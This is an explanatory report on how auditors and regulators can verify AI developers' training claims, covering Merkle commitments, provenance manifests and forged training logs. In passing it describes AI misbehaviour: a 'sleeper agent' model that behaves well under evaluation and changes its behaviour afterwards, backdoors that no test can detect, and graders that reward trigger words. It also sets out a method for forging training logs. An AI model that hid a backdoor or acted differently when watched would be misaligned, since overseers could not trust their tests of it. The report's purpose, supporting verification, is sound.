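# Verifying that an AI model was trained as its developer claims

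## What a training claim is and why it needs checking

A training claim is a developer's statement about how it produced an AI model. Examples are "we used only licensed text", "we built this model from scratch" and "we trained it to refuse requests for help with weapons". Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to document some of these matters. But Aguirre and Millet pointed out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that the documents come without technical proof, so anyone relying on them still has to trust the developer.

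The verifier is the party that checks the claim, which may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer, a court, or another state that has signed a treaty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) separates verification from ordinary evaluation, or assessment. Assessment means finding out which data went into a model, while verification means confirming or refuting a claim that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

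### The stages of a training run

A large language model consists of a fixed program and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which the program uses to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the weights in stages. For most commercial models, an outsider sees only the finished product and a report about it. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all the stages. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is closer to the usual case.

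A training run starts either from random weights or from the weights of an earlier model, which may be the developer's own or someone else's. The starting weights can affect how the trained model behaves. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two training runs that used the same tasks, task order and random seed but started from different checkpoints. One run broke the required output format in 0.34% of attempts, compared with 0.03% for the other. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for the starting point. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that developers publish under EU rules, lists "Not applicable" under "model dependencies" for Claude Opus 5. Critics who disputed the claim that the South Korean model Solar Open started from random weights had to base their argument on the finished weights.

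The developer then pretrains the model on text. For each position in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This value is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. The average is an objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. The developer decides which sources to include, what to filter out, how often to repeat a document and in which order the text arrives. The Olmo 3 team trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. For the larger model, the team ran the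 middle step twice in parallel and merged the results.

Outsiders can learn that Anthropic used more than 10 trillion tokens of text at the same stage of Claude Opus 5, because it ticked the highest of three boxes for size. The sources included Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed data, synthetic text, chats that users had allowed the company to use, and "acquired physical texts". In the form's field for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic listed kinds of site and the endings .com, .org and .net.

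The next stage is fine-tuning on sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. The training objective can stay the same. Many developers add preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the better of two answers, as judged by a person or an automated system. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that, for the predecessor of Olmo 3, another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. At this stage, a claim that the model "was trained to be honest" would therefore depend on how the prompt to GPT-4o was worded and how GPT-4o rated the answers.

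In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage, the model attempts tasks without being given answers to copy. A grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the score becomes the reward. In the runs of *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, the tasks came from 14 environments, including tool use, code and formatting. Each step used 256 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other 15. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success is 0.8 above the average of the others (1 − 3/15) and each failure is 0.27 below it (0 − 4/15). Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences. In these runs, an attempt got zero reward if it had a stray end-of-text marker or malformed tags around its reasoning trace, the text a model writes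 while working out its answer.

The developer's intention affects the weights only through the grader's score, so a faulty grader trains the model to do something else. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with graders that had known errors. Random errors only delayed learning, as did a pattern of marking correct answers wrong. When the grader passed wrong answers because they contained the word "Certainly", progress leveled off, and when the trigger was the word "python", training collapsed. A claim about the training objective therefore has to include the grader's code or prompt, because "We used reinforcement learning on mathematics" leaves out how answers were scored.

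For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything after pretraining took about 9 of 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings. Most claims about safety objectives concern this short part of training after pretraining. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic's overview of training covers this part in one sentence, which says that post-training and fine-tuning aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", a public document. Anthropic also ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own.

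Developers often withhold this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found that training data and computing power were among the topics they disclosed least about. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, since AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and no longer did in 2025.

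A published training recipe does not prove that anyone followed it, as Aguirre and Millet argue. Some developers release nearly everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a recent model released with checkpoints from every major stage. Even then, training twice with the same code and data generally gives two different sets of weights, so an outsider cannot expect to confirm the recipe by reproducing the model exactly.

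### Arguing from construction

Testing a model can give some confidence in it, but no feasible test covers every input. A developer or an intruder can exploit this by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *OVIG* (2026), which covers organisations that pay others to train their models, warns that benchmark tests of the returned model can miss backdoors. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well under evaluation and changed its behaviour afterwards.

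Assurance from construction starts with the training process. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a software build. The training data correspond to some of the components that a program depends on, the training code to its source code, and the finished model to the compiled program. Someone who knows what went into a build can rule certain things out of the result. A developer might use the same reasoning to support a claim that its model learned nothing from a certain archive of pathogen research.

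1. The run started from random weights, so nothing came in with them.
2. The data at every later stage excluded the archive and any text derived from it.
3. No other training took place.

If all three statements hold, the archive cannot have shaped the weights. No amount of questioning the finished model would establish that as firmly.

An argument of this kind can form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, since it chose the training process and holds the records.

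The argument fails if the process it describes is not the one that ran. Reuel and colleagues give the plainest example: an auditor may show that a dataset contains nothing harmful, while the developer trained on a different one. Written out in full, a training claim has the form

W = T(W₀, D, C, s)

where the training procedure T turns starting weights W₀, ordered data D, code and settings C (graders included) and random seeds s into the final weights W. A verifier has to tie the model that people actually use to every term on the right. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sets out to let a member of the public do this cheaply for the data, without trusting the developer and without seeing the details of the training.

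Confirming how a model was trained is almost enough to prove what was excluded from training, but not to prove that the model will behave well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that confirming only that a developer used reinforcement learning may be of little value until researchers better understand how safety depends on training methods. It says that checking whether a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a constitution is possible in principle, but that how to do so in practice is an open problem.

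### Mistake, omission and deception

A training claim can be false because the developer made a mistake, left something out, or lied. How far a verifier can rely on the developer's own records depends on which of these happened.

A developer may make a false claim by honest mistake, believing it to be true. For example, a filter may fail, a settings file may point to the wrong dataset, or a grader may score reasoning traces that it was never meant to receive. The last of these has happened. In such cases the records are genuine and often contain the error, so a competent outsider who reads them has a fair chance of finding it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit and expect even the lower two to catch some such errors. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million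 or more at the second.

A training report can omit something important even if every statement in it is true. For example, after the first round of reinforcement learning, one OLMo 2 model scored lower on two mathematics benchmarks than an earlier version had, so the team ran two extra rounds on those benchmarks' training sets. The team disclosed the extra rounds, but a report without them would still have contained only true statements. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to produce plenty of this kind of under-reporting, even without malice. Checking the records for errors will not reveal an omission, so the verifier also needs evidence that they are complete, such as an account of everything the developer's chips did during the period they cover. Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things a second-level audit cannot detect. Their third level can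 find the major ones, given adequate accounting for compute.

A developer willing to lie can invent a log or falsify the records of its chips, so a verifier needs evidence that the developer cannot forge: hardware-signed statements, tamper-evident logs, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams. This is the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was feasible yet, but thought the fourth might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

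Omission and deception can look identical to a verifier, because the difference lies in the developer's intent, which the verifier cannot observe. The verifier therefore has to decide in advance which kind of falsehood it must be able to rule out, and ask for evidence that would do so.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Much of the stronger evidence relies on hash functions, a tool from cryptography that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same input always gives the same output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output, or to work back from the output to an unpredictable input.

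A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. A developer publishes the hash of a data file on the day training starts. A year later, it gives the file to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the developer has changed even one character, the two hashes will differ. The published hash doesn't reveal the file's content, but anyone who guesses the content can confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, a developer with guessable content adds a long random number before hashing and reveals it together with the file.

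Hashing works for weights too. Reuel and colleagues describe a "training transcript" that combines hashed snapshots of the weights with information about the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing hashes from training, evaluation and deployment to confirm that all three involved the same model.

A single hash is awkward for a dataset of a billion documents, because checking one document means processing all of them. A Merkle tree removes the difficulty. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

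| Level | What the developer computes |
|---|---|
| Documents | a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D) |
| Pairs | ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d) |
| Root | r = H(ab, cd) |

The developer publishes only the root r. To prove later that C belongs to the set, it shows C, d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with r. Proving that one document belongs to a set of four takes two supporting hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

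Meiklejohn and colleagues propose structures of this kind so that developers can prove a document's absence as well as its presence. One way is to sort the hashes before building the tree. If a disputed document's hash would fall between the third and fourth entries, the developer proves that those two entries are adjacent, so the document's hash is not in the list. The proof works only if the whole list is sorted. It also covers only the exact text, since changing a single comma produces an unrelated hash.

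A commitment fixes what a file contained on the day of publication, but it does not prove that the developer used that file in the training run. A developer can commit to a clean dataset, train on a different one, and open the commitment a year later without revealing any inconsistency.

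## Deciding which claims can be verified at all

After committing to a dataset, a developer still has to show that it trained on that dataset. The difficulty depends on the exact claim. "We trained on the licensed archive" is true if the archive was used in even one training step, but "We trained only on the licensed archive" covers every step of the run and anything that happened before or after it.

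### Six kinds of claim

An inclusion claim is a claim that the developer used certain data. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a public trust that would license training data to AI companies, and they needed a way to tell whether a company had used it. They suggested hiding secret pairs in the data, each made up of an input and a key, so that a model trained on the data would output the key when given the input. If the trust queries the finished model and gets the keys back, the model was almost certainly trained on the data. A similar technique already let attackers make a model give a particular picture a caption of their choice by altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images. But Chan and colleagues did not know whether any method could meet all their conditions, which include that the company cannot find the pairs and that the model works about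 as well as it would have without them.

An exclusion claim is a claim that the developer did not use something, or used nothing beyond what it has listed. Hidden keys can't verify such a claim, because a model trained on both the trust's data and the company's own will still return the keys. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted the company to hand over its training log so that the trust could replay parts of it, a scheme known as proof-of-learning.

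Quantity claims are about how much computing power or data the developer used. A genuine log shows that the developer did at least the work recorded in it. To show that it did no more, the developer must also account for all its other chips. The model's performance can serve as a rough check on claims about data. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing how much data a company requests from the trust with how much a model of that quality would normally need.

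In a procedure claim, the developer names the algorithm and the loss (the objective that training lowers). The verifier needs the code, settings and log to re-run logged steps and check whether that procedure leads from one checkpoint to the next.

Lineage claims are about the starting weights. If a developer trained a model from scratch, its starting weights should look like random draws. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues) checks this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with the distribution they supposedly came from. In the paper's experiments, fewer than ten training updates pushed the test's p-value below 0.01, so even very lightly trained weights fail. However, the test can only examine the starting weights that the developer submits, and the real run may have started from others.

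Purpose claims, such as "we trained the model to be honest", combine a claim about procedure (what the data and graders rewarded) with a claim about what the developer wanted or what the model learned. A training log cannot establish the second claim, so a verifier has to turn a purpose claim into a procedure claim before it can check anything.

### How to forge a training log

Most of these checks rely on the log, but a log has more than one possible explanation. At each step, the training algorithm computes, for each example in a batch, the change in the weights that would reduce the loss on that example, then applies the average of these changes. Quite different batches can have nearly the same average and so produce nearly the same update.

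Suppose a model has a single weight. One batch contains two examples that call for changes of +3 and +1, and another contains two that call for +2.5 and +1.5. The changes in each batch average to +2, so nobody could tell which batch the developer used by comparing the weight before and after the update.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack they call forging. They imagined a developer that must remove someone's data from a model but doesn't want to pay to retrain it. The developer has a genuine log of the original run, which it edits as follows.

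1. It finds every step whose batch contained the unwanted example.
2. For each of those steps, it draws many alternative batches from the rest of the dataset.
3. It computes the update that each alternative would have produced, and keeps the batch that comes closest to the next logged checkpoint.
4. It writes that batch into the log in place of the real one and leaves all the checkpoints alone.

A verifier who replays an edited step will get a result almost identical to the next checkpoint and may attribute the small difference to rounding. The model has not changed, but its log now describes a run without the unwanted example, and the log is spoofed if it passes the check.

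The attack takes little compute. If the example appeared once in each of 20 passes through the data and the developer tries 200 alternatives each time, it has to compute 4,000 batch updates. The developer already has a real training history and edits only a few steps, whereas a thief who had copied only the final weights would have to invent the entire history.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged step's result and the logged checkpoint was about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the full dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

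Their theory explains why large batches help the forger. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates from individual examples and b the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a batch's average update lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two batches whose averages are close to the mean also have averages close to each other, so the forger can substitute one batch for the other.

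Thudi and colleagues also proved that the problem remains, in general, at any tolerance above zero. Almost any dataset can be extended to a larger one that the developer can forge using a completely separate dataset, provided the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing fresh data. A valid log therefore shows one possible history of the weights, and others may fit equally well. In their view, auditors can verify a claim about unlearning only if it is a claim to have used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They kept the training algorithm fixed and left open what happens if the forger can change that too.

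Forging threatens more than privacy and copyright. A developer could train on the archive of pathogen research, forge a log that contains none of it, and still have the model that the archive produced. Showing that the same weights could have come from harmless data doesn't show that the harmful data made no difference, because the forger picks the replacement batches to imitate its effect. Thudi and colleagues built on an attack by Shumailov and colleagues, who had found that the order of training examples alone can teach a model behaviour that is absent from the dataset. The argument from construction therefore depends on the true order of the data as well as its content.

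### Forged logs as a defence

Two years later, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forging to contest membership inference. Membership inference means examining a finished model to judge whether a certain record was in its training data. In their scenario, an outsider correctly concludes that a record was used, and the developer responds with a forged log that omits the record. Kong and colleagues call this log a proof of repudiation.

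They reused forged batches across many records, so a developer could prepare such a defence for its entire training set in advance. They produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the digits in MNIST and 87.8% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. They counted a repudiation as valid if the forged run ended close to the original weights and the membership test gave the same result for both models. They did not check whether the remaining gap was small enough to pass for reproduction error, the difference between two honest runs of the same steps.

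The method fails for unusual records, because the rest of the dataset may contain nothing with a similar effect on the weights. Kong and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier trained on one example at a time. If every other example lies in a flat subspace of the data and the disputed example lies outside it, their algorithm can't find a substitute. For the same reason, a specialised archive might be harder to hide than an ordinary news story, though Kong and colleagues tested only images.

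### How good the forgeries are

Later researchers questioned whether forged steps are close enough to fool a careful verifier. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check on a checkpoint. If they hold, no other set of examples could have produced exactly that training step. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Baluta, who presented the work, said courts could use it to settle copyright disputes over training data "beyond reasonable doubt".

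The disagreement arises because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step, while Baluta's test allows none. A verifier can require zero error if it has the original software, random seeds and hardware, but it often won't have the hardware.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the errors that arise when training steps are re-run honestly. They trained four small networks, re-ran the logged steps on the same and on different chips, and compared the results with forged steps. For the digit network that Thudi and colleagues had used, honest re-runs on the same type of chip differed by about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the 10⁻⁶ error that had seemed small in 2021. In the two more precise number formats they tried, when the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest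 honest error.

The forger does better when it has to replace only one example in a batch, because the other examples dilute the difference. In bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, forging one example in 100 sometimes gave errors no larger than those from honest training. The results varied a lot during a run, and the forger did worst where the model still had a high loss on the example. Since the forger has to replace the example everywhere it appears, one badly forged step can expose the forgery.

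These networks, the biggest of which had 5.7 million weights, are not a good guide to the largest models. Developers of large language models commonly train in bfloat16 with very large batches, and may show the model a given document only once or twice, all of which makes forgery easier.

Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier sets it at 10⁻⁸, the error it sees on its own chip. An honest developer who trained on another type of chip may produce errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail the check. Raising the tolerance so that honest developers pass also allows forgers larger errors.

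A perfect forgery would avoid the problem, since the replacement batch would produce exactly the same update. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for simple fully connected networks trained on one example at a time. With larger batches, infinitely many replacements can exist, but they generally contain impossible data, such as pixel values that no image file allows. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a replacement made of valid images may be computationally infeasible.

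Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much of the space of possible data a forger could use. Under mild assumptions, that share scales as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a change to the data barely affects the update. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times tighter cuts the share to a ten-billionth of its previous size. Random sampling, which Thudi and colleagues relied on, would almost never find usable data. A cleverer search might, and defences such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) are designed to counter the two known methods of approximate forgery. Thudi and colleagues had expected such an arms race.

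### Committing before the run

A developer that commits to its data before training gives up most of its freedom to forge. A forger picks replacement batches by comparing them with checkpoints, which exist only after the run. If the developer has already published the root of a Merkle tree over its ordered batches, it can't swap them later.

Thudi and colleagues considered a rule against changing a log but rejected it because the developer could simply create a new one. Requiring the developer to commit to the training batches in advance has a similar weakness. The developer could train in secret, forge the log, commit to the forged batches and only then announce that training has begun. Thudi and colleagues thought that allowing only one training run might help but would be difficult to enforce.

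A verifier can make the secret rehearsal useless by supplying a random number after the commitment and requiring that the starting weights and the order of the data both be derived from it. The rehearsed checkpoints then begin from the wrong weights. The developer could still slip in other data during the announced run, but each step would have to produce weights within the tolerance of those the committed batch would produce. The tolerance still matters because small deviations might add up over a million steps.

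Committing in advance works only for future runs, and it suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own attempts during training. For reinforcement learning, the developer can commit to the tasks, the grader and the seeds, but not to the text that the model will produce.

### Why exclusion claims are harder to prove

A single piece of positive evidence can support an inclusion claim. The model may return a hidden key, or the developer may identify the training step that used the data and let the verifier replay it. A developer could forge evidence of inclusion too, by logging licensed data it never used, but hidden keys at least provide evidence that does not depend on the log.

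To verify an exclusion claim, the verifier has to check all of the model's training. Suliman and colleagues note that proving a model's training data from a log requires recomputing every step, which may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data. The log also covers only one run, and the developer may train the model further afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company renting out the chips could check that the model it is asked to run matches a hash of the verified weights. They see little that the verifier can do if the developer uses its own hardware and nobody else has the weights.

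Silence from the finished model proves little either, because a model need not reproduce a document it has seen.

It can also be unclear what a developer has excluded. Thudi and colleagues ask what should happen if two people supply identical records and one of them withdraws. The developer could say that it used only the other copy, and the weights would be the same either way. The problem is harder for the pathogen archive, because its papers may also exist on other websites, in summaries, or in the outputs of a model trained on them. A developer may be able to prove that it never used files from the archive, and perhaps that no batch contained the archive's exact text. Proving that no information from the archive reached the model is much harder, and the developer has to specify which of these it is claiming.

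### Checking the result instead of the history

A verifier who can't establish how a model came about can try to check how good it is. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began the study of this approach in 2021 under the name PAC verification (for "probably approximately correct"). A verifier with limited resources wants a good prediction rule from some family F. A powerful prover, whom the verifier does not trust, offers to help find one. The two exchange messages, and the verifier then either accepts a rule h or rejects. Whatever the prover does, the verifier will with high probability not accept a rule unless

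error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any rule in F) + ε

If the best rule in the family has an error rate of 8% and ε is 2%, an accepted rule almost certainly has an error rate of at most 10%. The verifier learns nothing about where the rule came from. The guarantee is the same even if the prover trained the rule on stolen data or copied it from a rival.

This makes PAC verification useful to a customer who has paid for an accurate model, but much less useful to a regulator, because the error is an average over typical inputs. A backdoor whose trigger appears once in a billion inputs adds at most a billionth to that error. Existing protocols are also far from working for language models. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* constructs them for certain classes of Boolean functions, which give yes-or-no answers, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still defines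 the problem for data with two possible labels.

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. For some kinds of network, this holds even if the tester has full access to the weights. A clean test of the finished model therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted by a capable and dishonest developer, and the remaining option is to argue from how the model was built.

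| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Can that evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: "we used this data" | A replayed step with data committed in advance, or hidden keys that the model returns | Yes for a new run; no proven method yet for hidden keys |
| Exclusion: "we used nothing else" | Commitments before the run, a check of every step, and an account of all training before and after it | In principle for particular files or exact text; hardly for information that can arrive by other routes |
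| Quantity: "at least this much compute" | A genuine log of that much work | Yes |
| Quantity: "at most this much compute" | An account of every chip available to the developer | Only with evidence from outside the log |
| Procedure: "we used this algorithm and loss" | Code, settings and a log that the verifier can replay within a tight tolerance | Yes for the logged steps, unless another procedure could imitate them |
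| Lineage: "we trained from scratch" | Starting weights derived from a random number that the verifier supplied | Yes for a new run; afterwards, a test shows only that the submitted weights look random |
| Purpose: "we trained it to be honest" | The data, graders and instructions meant to achieve the purpose, and proof that the developer used them | For the procedure, yes; a log can't show what the developer intended or what the model learned |

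## Recording where the training data came from

A developer that wants to prove claims about its data has to keep records from the day it starts collecting, because web pages change and disappear. The basic record is a manifest, a list with one entry for every document. For an article from a biology archive, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | PubMed Central, with the article's number |
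| Date collected | 14 March 2026 |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0, as stated on the page |
| Author | Human, or the name and version of a model |
| Made from | Hashes of any documents used to write this one |
| Filters | Language check, quality score, removal of personal data, with the code version of each |
| Dataset version | 3 |
| Hash as collected | SHA-256 of the downloaded file |
| Hash as trained | SHA-256 of the text after filtering |

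The developer hashes each entry in the manifest, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and publishes the root before training starts. Each entry contains the hash of its document, so changing either the text or the developer's recorded claims about it would change the root. The developer can later show an auditor an entry without revealing the text. At about 500 bytes per entry, a manifest for a billion documents would be 500 gigabytes.

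An entry needs two hashes because developers rarely train on a document exactly as they found it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six openly released models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes removing unwanted lines and personal information from web pages. The team then added one to five questions with answers, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, to high-quality pages of more than 300 words. A publisher who hashed its original page would find no match in a list of hashes of the final texts. The developer could truthfully prove that the page's hash was absent, even though the model had trained on the page. If the entry also has the hash of the downloaded file, a publisher that still has an identical copy can search for that hash instead.

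Removing duplicates can also distort the record. The K2 team drew its web collection from 19 sources, and when a document appeared in several, it kept the copy from the source ranked highest on a fixed list. PubMed Central ranks above the general web crawls, so the team would keep the PubMed Central copy of a paper found in both. If the two copies carried different licences, the ranking would determine which licence appeared in the manifest. An entry should therefore also name the copies that the developer dropped.

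### Proving that a document is in the list, or is not

Proving that a document is in a list of a billion takes 30 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. For the K2 team's 7.75 billion annotated web documents, each proof would need 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

If the tree is unsorted, the developer can prove that the disputed document is absent only by handing over the full list, because each Merkle proof shows what is at one position and the document could be at any of the others. For a billion documents, the hashes alone take up 32 gigabytes. With a sorted tree, the proofs for the two neighbouring entries need at most 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes.

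But training uses the documents in shuffled order, so a verifier who wants to replay part of the run needs a tree in that order. The developer has to publish the roots of both trees and show that the trees contain the same documents.

A sorted tree also leaks a little information with every proof of absence, because the developer must reveal the neighbouring hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid this by using a secret key to compute each document's position in the tree, which scatters the entries at random. The developer proves that it computed the position correctly and that the document is not there. In their benchmark, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

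*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) applies a similar structure to the case of a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on its customers' records. The bank commits to its authorised records, and an auditor checks every training example against that commitment without seeing the raw data. Each check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. For a billion examples, that would come to 20 terabytes and, if one machine did the checks in sequence, 52 days. Sharma tested the protocol only for linear and logistic regression, on credit-card data with up to 23 features. The protocol also uses two commitments to the training data in different formats, and does not yet prove that both cover the same data.

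### Signatures, bills of materials and ledgers

A root on the developer's own website is weak evidence, because the developer could replace it or show different roots to different people. Software publishers have the same problem with programs. One solution is to sign each file and record the signature in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

Meiklejohn and colleagues extended one such system, Sigstore, to AI models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that typically expires after about ten minutes. The publisher then signs the model's hash with a temporary key and sends the signature to the log. Users can confirm that they have the same file as everyone else, and the publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make. Signing Llama-3.1-405B, whose files total 2.3 terabytes, took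 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. Models under 50 gigabytes took one to two seconds.

Few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, offers an older kind of signature, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of its models use it. The main index of Python software dropped a similar option because uptake was low and users could not verify many of the signatures.

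A signature shows who published a file but not how they made it. A bill of materials lists the file's components, which for a model include datasets and earlier models. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest including the data commitment in that list. Software companies also use build attestations, in which the service that compiled a program signs a statement linking the hashes of the source code and components to the hash of the result. For a model, the statement would link the data root, training code and starting checkpoint to the final weights. If the developer runs the signing service, a verifier still has to trust the developer.

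A training ledger records the steps in between. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for data markets, where sellers want evidence of what their data contributed to a model.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the list of document identifiers and to the starting weights.
2. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the test results and a commitment to the new weights.
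3. It links each entry to the previous ones with a hash chain, hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ).

If the developer later edits entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every hash after it will change. An auditor recomputes the data root and the chain, checks that the first weights match the expected starting weights and the last weights match the claimed model, and looks for contradictions in the recorded results.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that the training steps are correct. A developer could invent every batch in the ledger and still pass, as long as the hashes agreed. The root also covers the documents' identifiers but not their text, so the developer could swap a document and keep its identifier unless the identifier is a hash of the text. The developer could also rewrite the whole ledger and recompute the chain if nobody else held the final hash. Xu and colleagues suggest putting that hash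 on a blockchain, but leave this to future work. Their experiments on public data used a simple classifier with 12 training examples per subject area, so they give little indication of how much overhead a ledger would add for a language model.

### What fully open releases let anyone check

When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can read it instead of relying on proofs about it. The Allen Institute did this for Olmo 3, so anyone can search the training text for a particular paper, rerun the filters, or hash the files to make an independent manifest. The institute's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

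A release can take time to become as open as its developer announced. When K2 Horizon launched on 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026), the university behind the models, announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. The director of one of its laboratories said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, reported that the datasets linked from the model cards were not accessible. The card for the largest model included a promise to release the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints later, as did IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, the card for one of the mid-sized models.

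The K2 team has since released much of this material. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of data. An outsider can now look for a disputed document in five large datasets and see how the team selected and shuffled the web text.

The release still lacks some of the data. For pretraining, the team also used public datasets from other organisations, which supplied a pool of about 9.4 trillion tokens. It doesn't redistribute these datasets, so a verifier has to get each one from its owner and check that it is the same version. Most claims about safety objectives concern the stages after pretraining, and for those the team released the pipelines that produce the data but not the data itself. Running a pipeline again will generally produce different text, because the pipelines use language models, which usually choose words partly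 at random. A verifier therefore can't use the pipelines to tell whether a particular document was in the original data.

### What a correct record can miss

A hash can show that an entry has not changed, but not that it is true. If someone uploads a copyrighted textbook to a website and labels it free to use, a developer may copy that label into its manifest in good faith, and every hash will still match. The root's publication date shows that the entry existed by then, but not that the developer collected the document on the day it claims. Better evidence of origin, such as a supplier's signature on the file or a matching copy in Common Crawl's public archive, has to come from someone else. A hash also doesn't show that a document is accurate. The K2 team did not check most of its model-written pretraining text for errors, reasoning that a wrong answer may still contain thousands of useful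 tokens.

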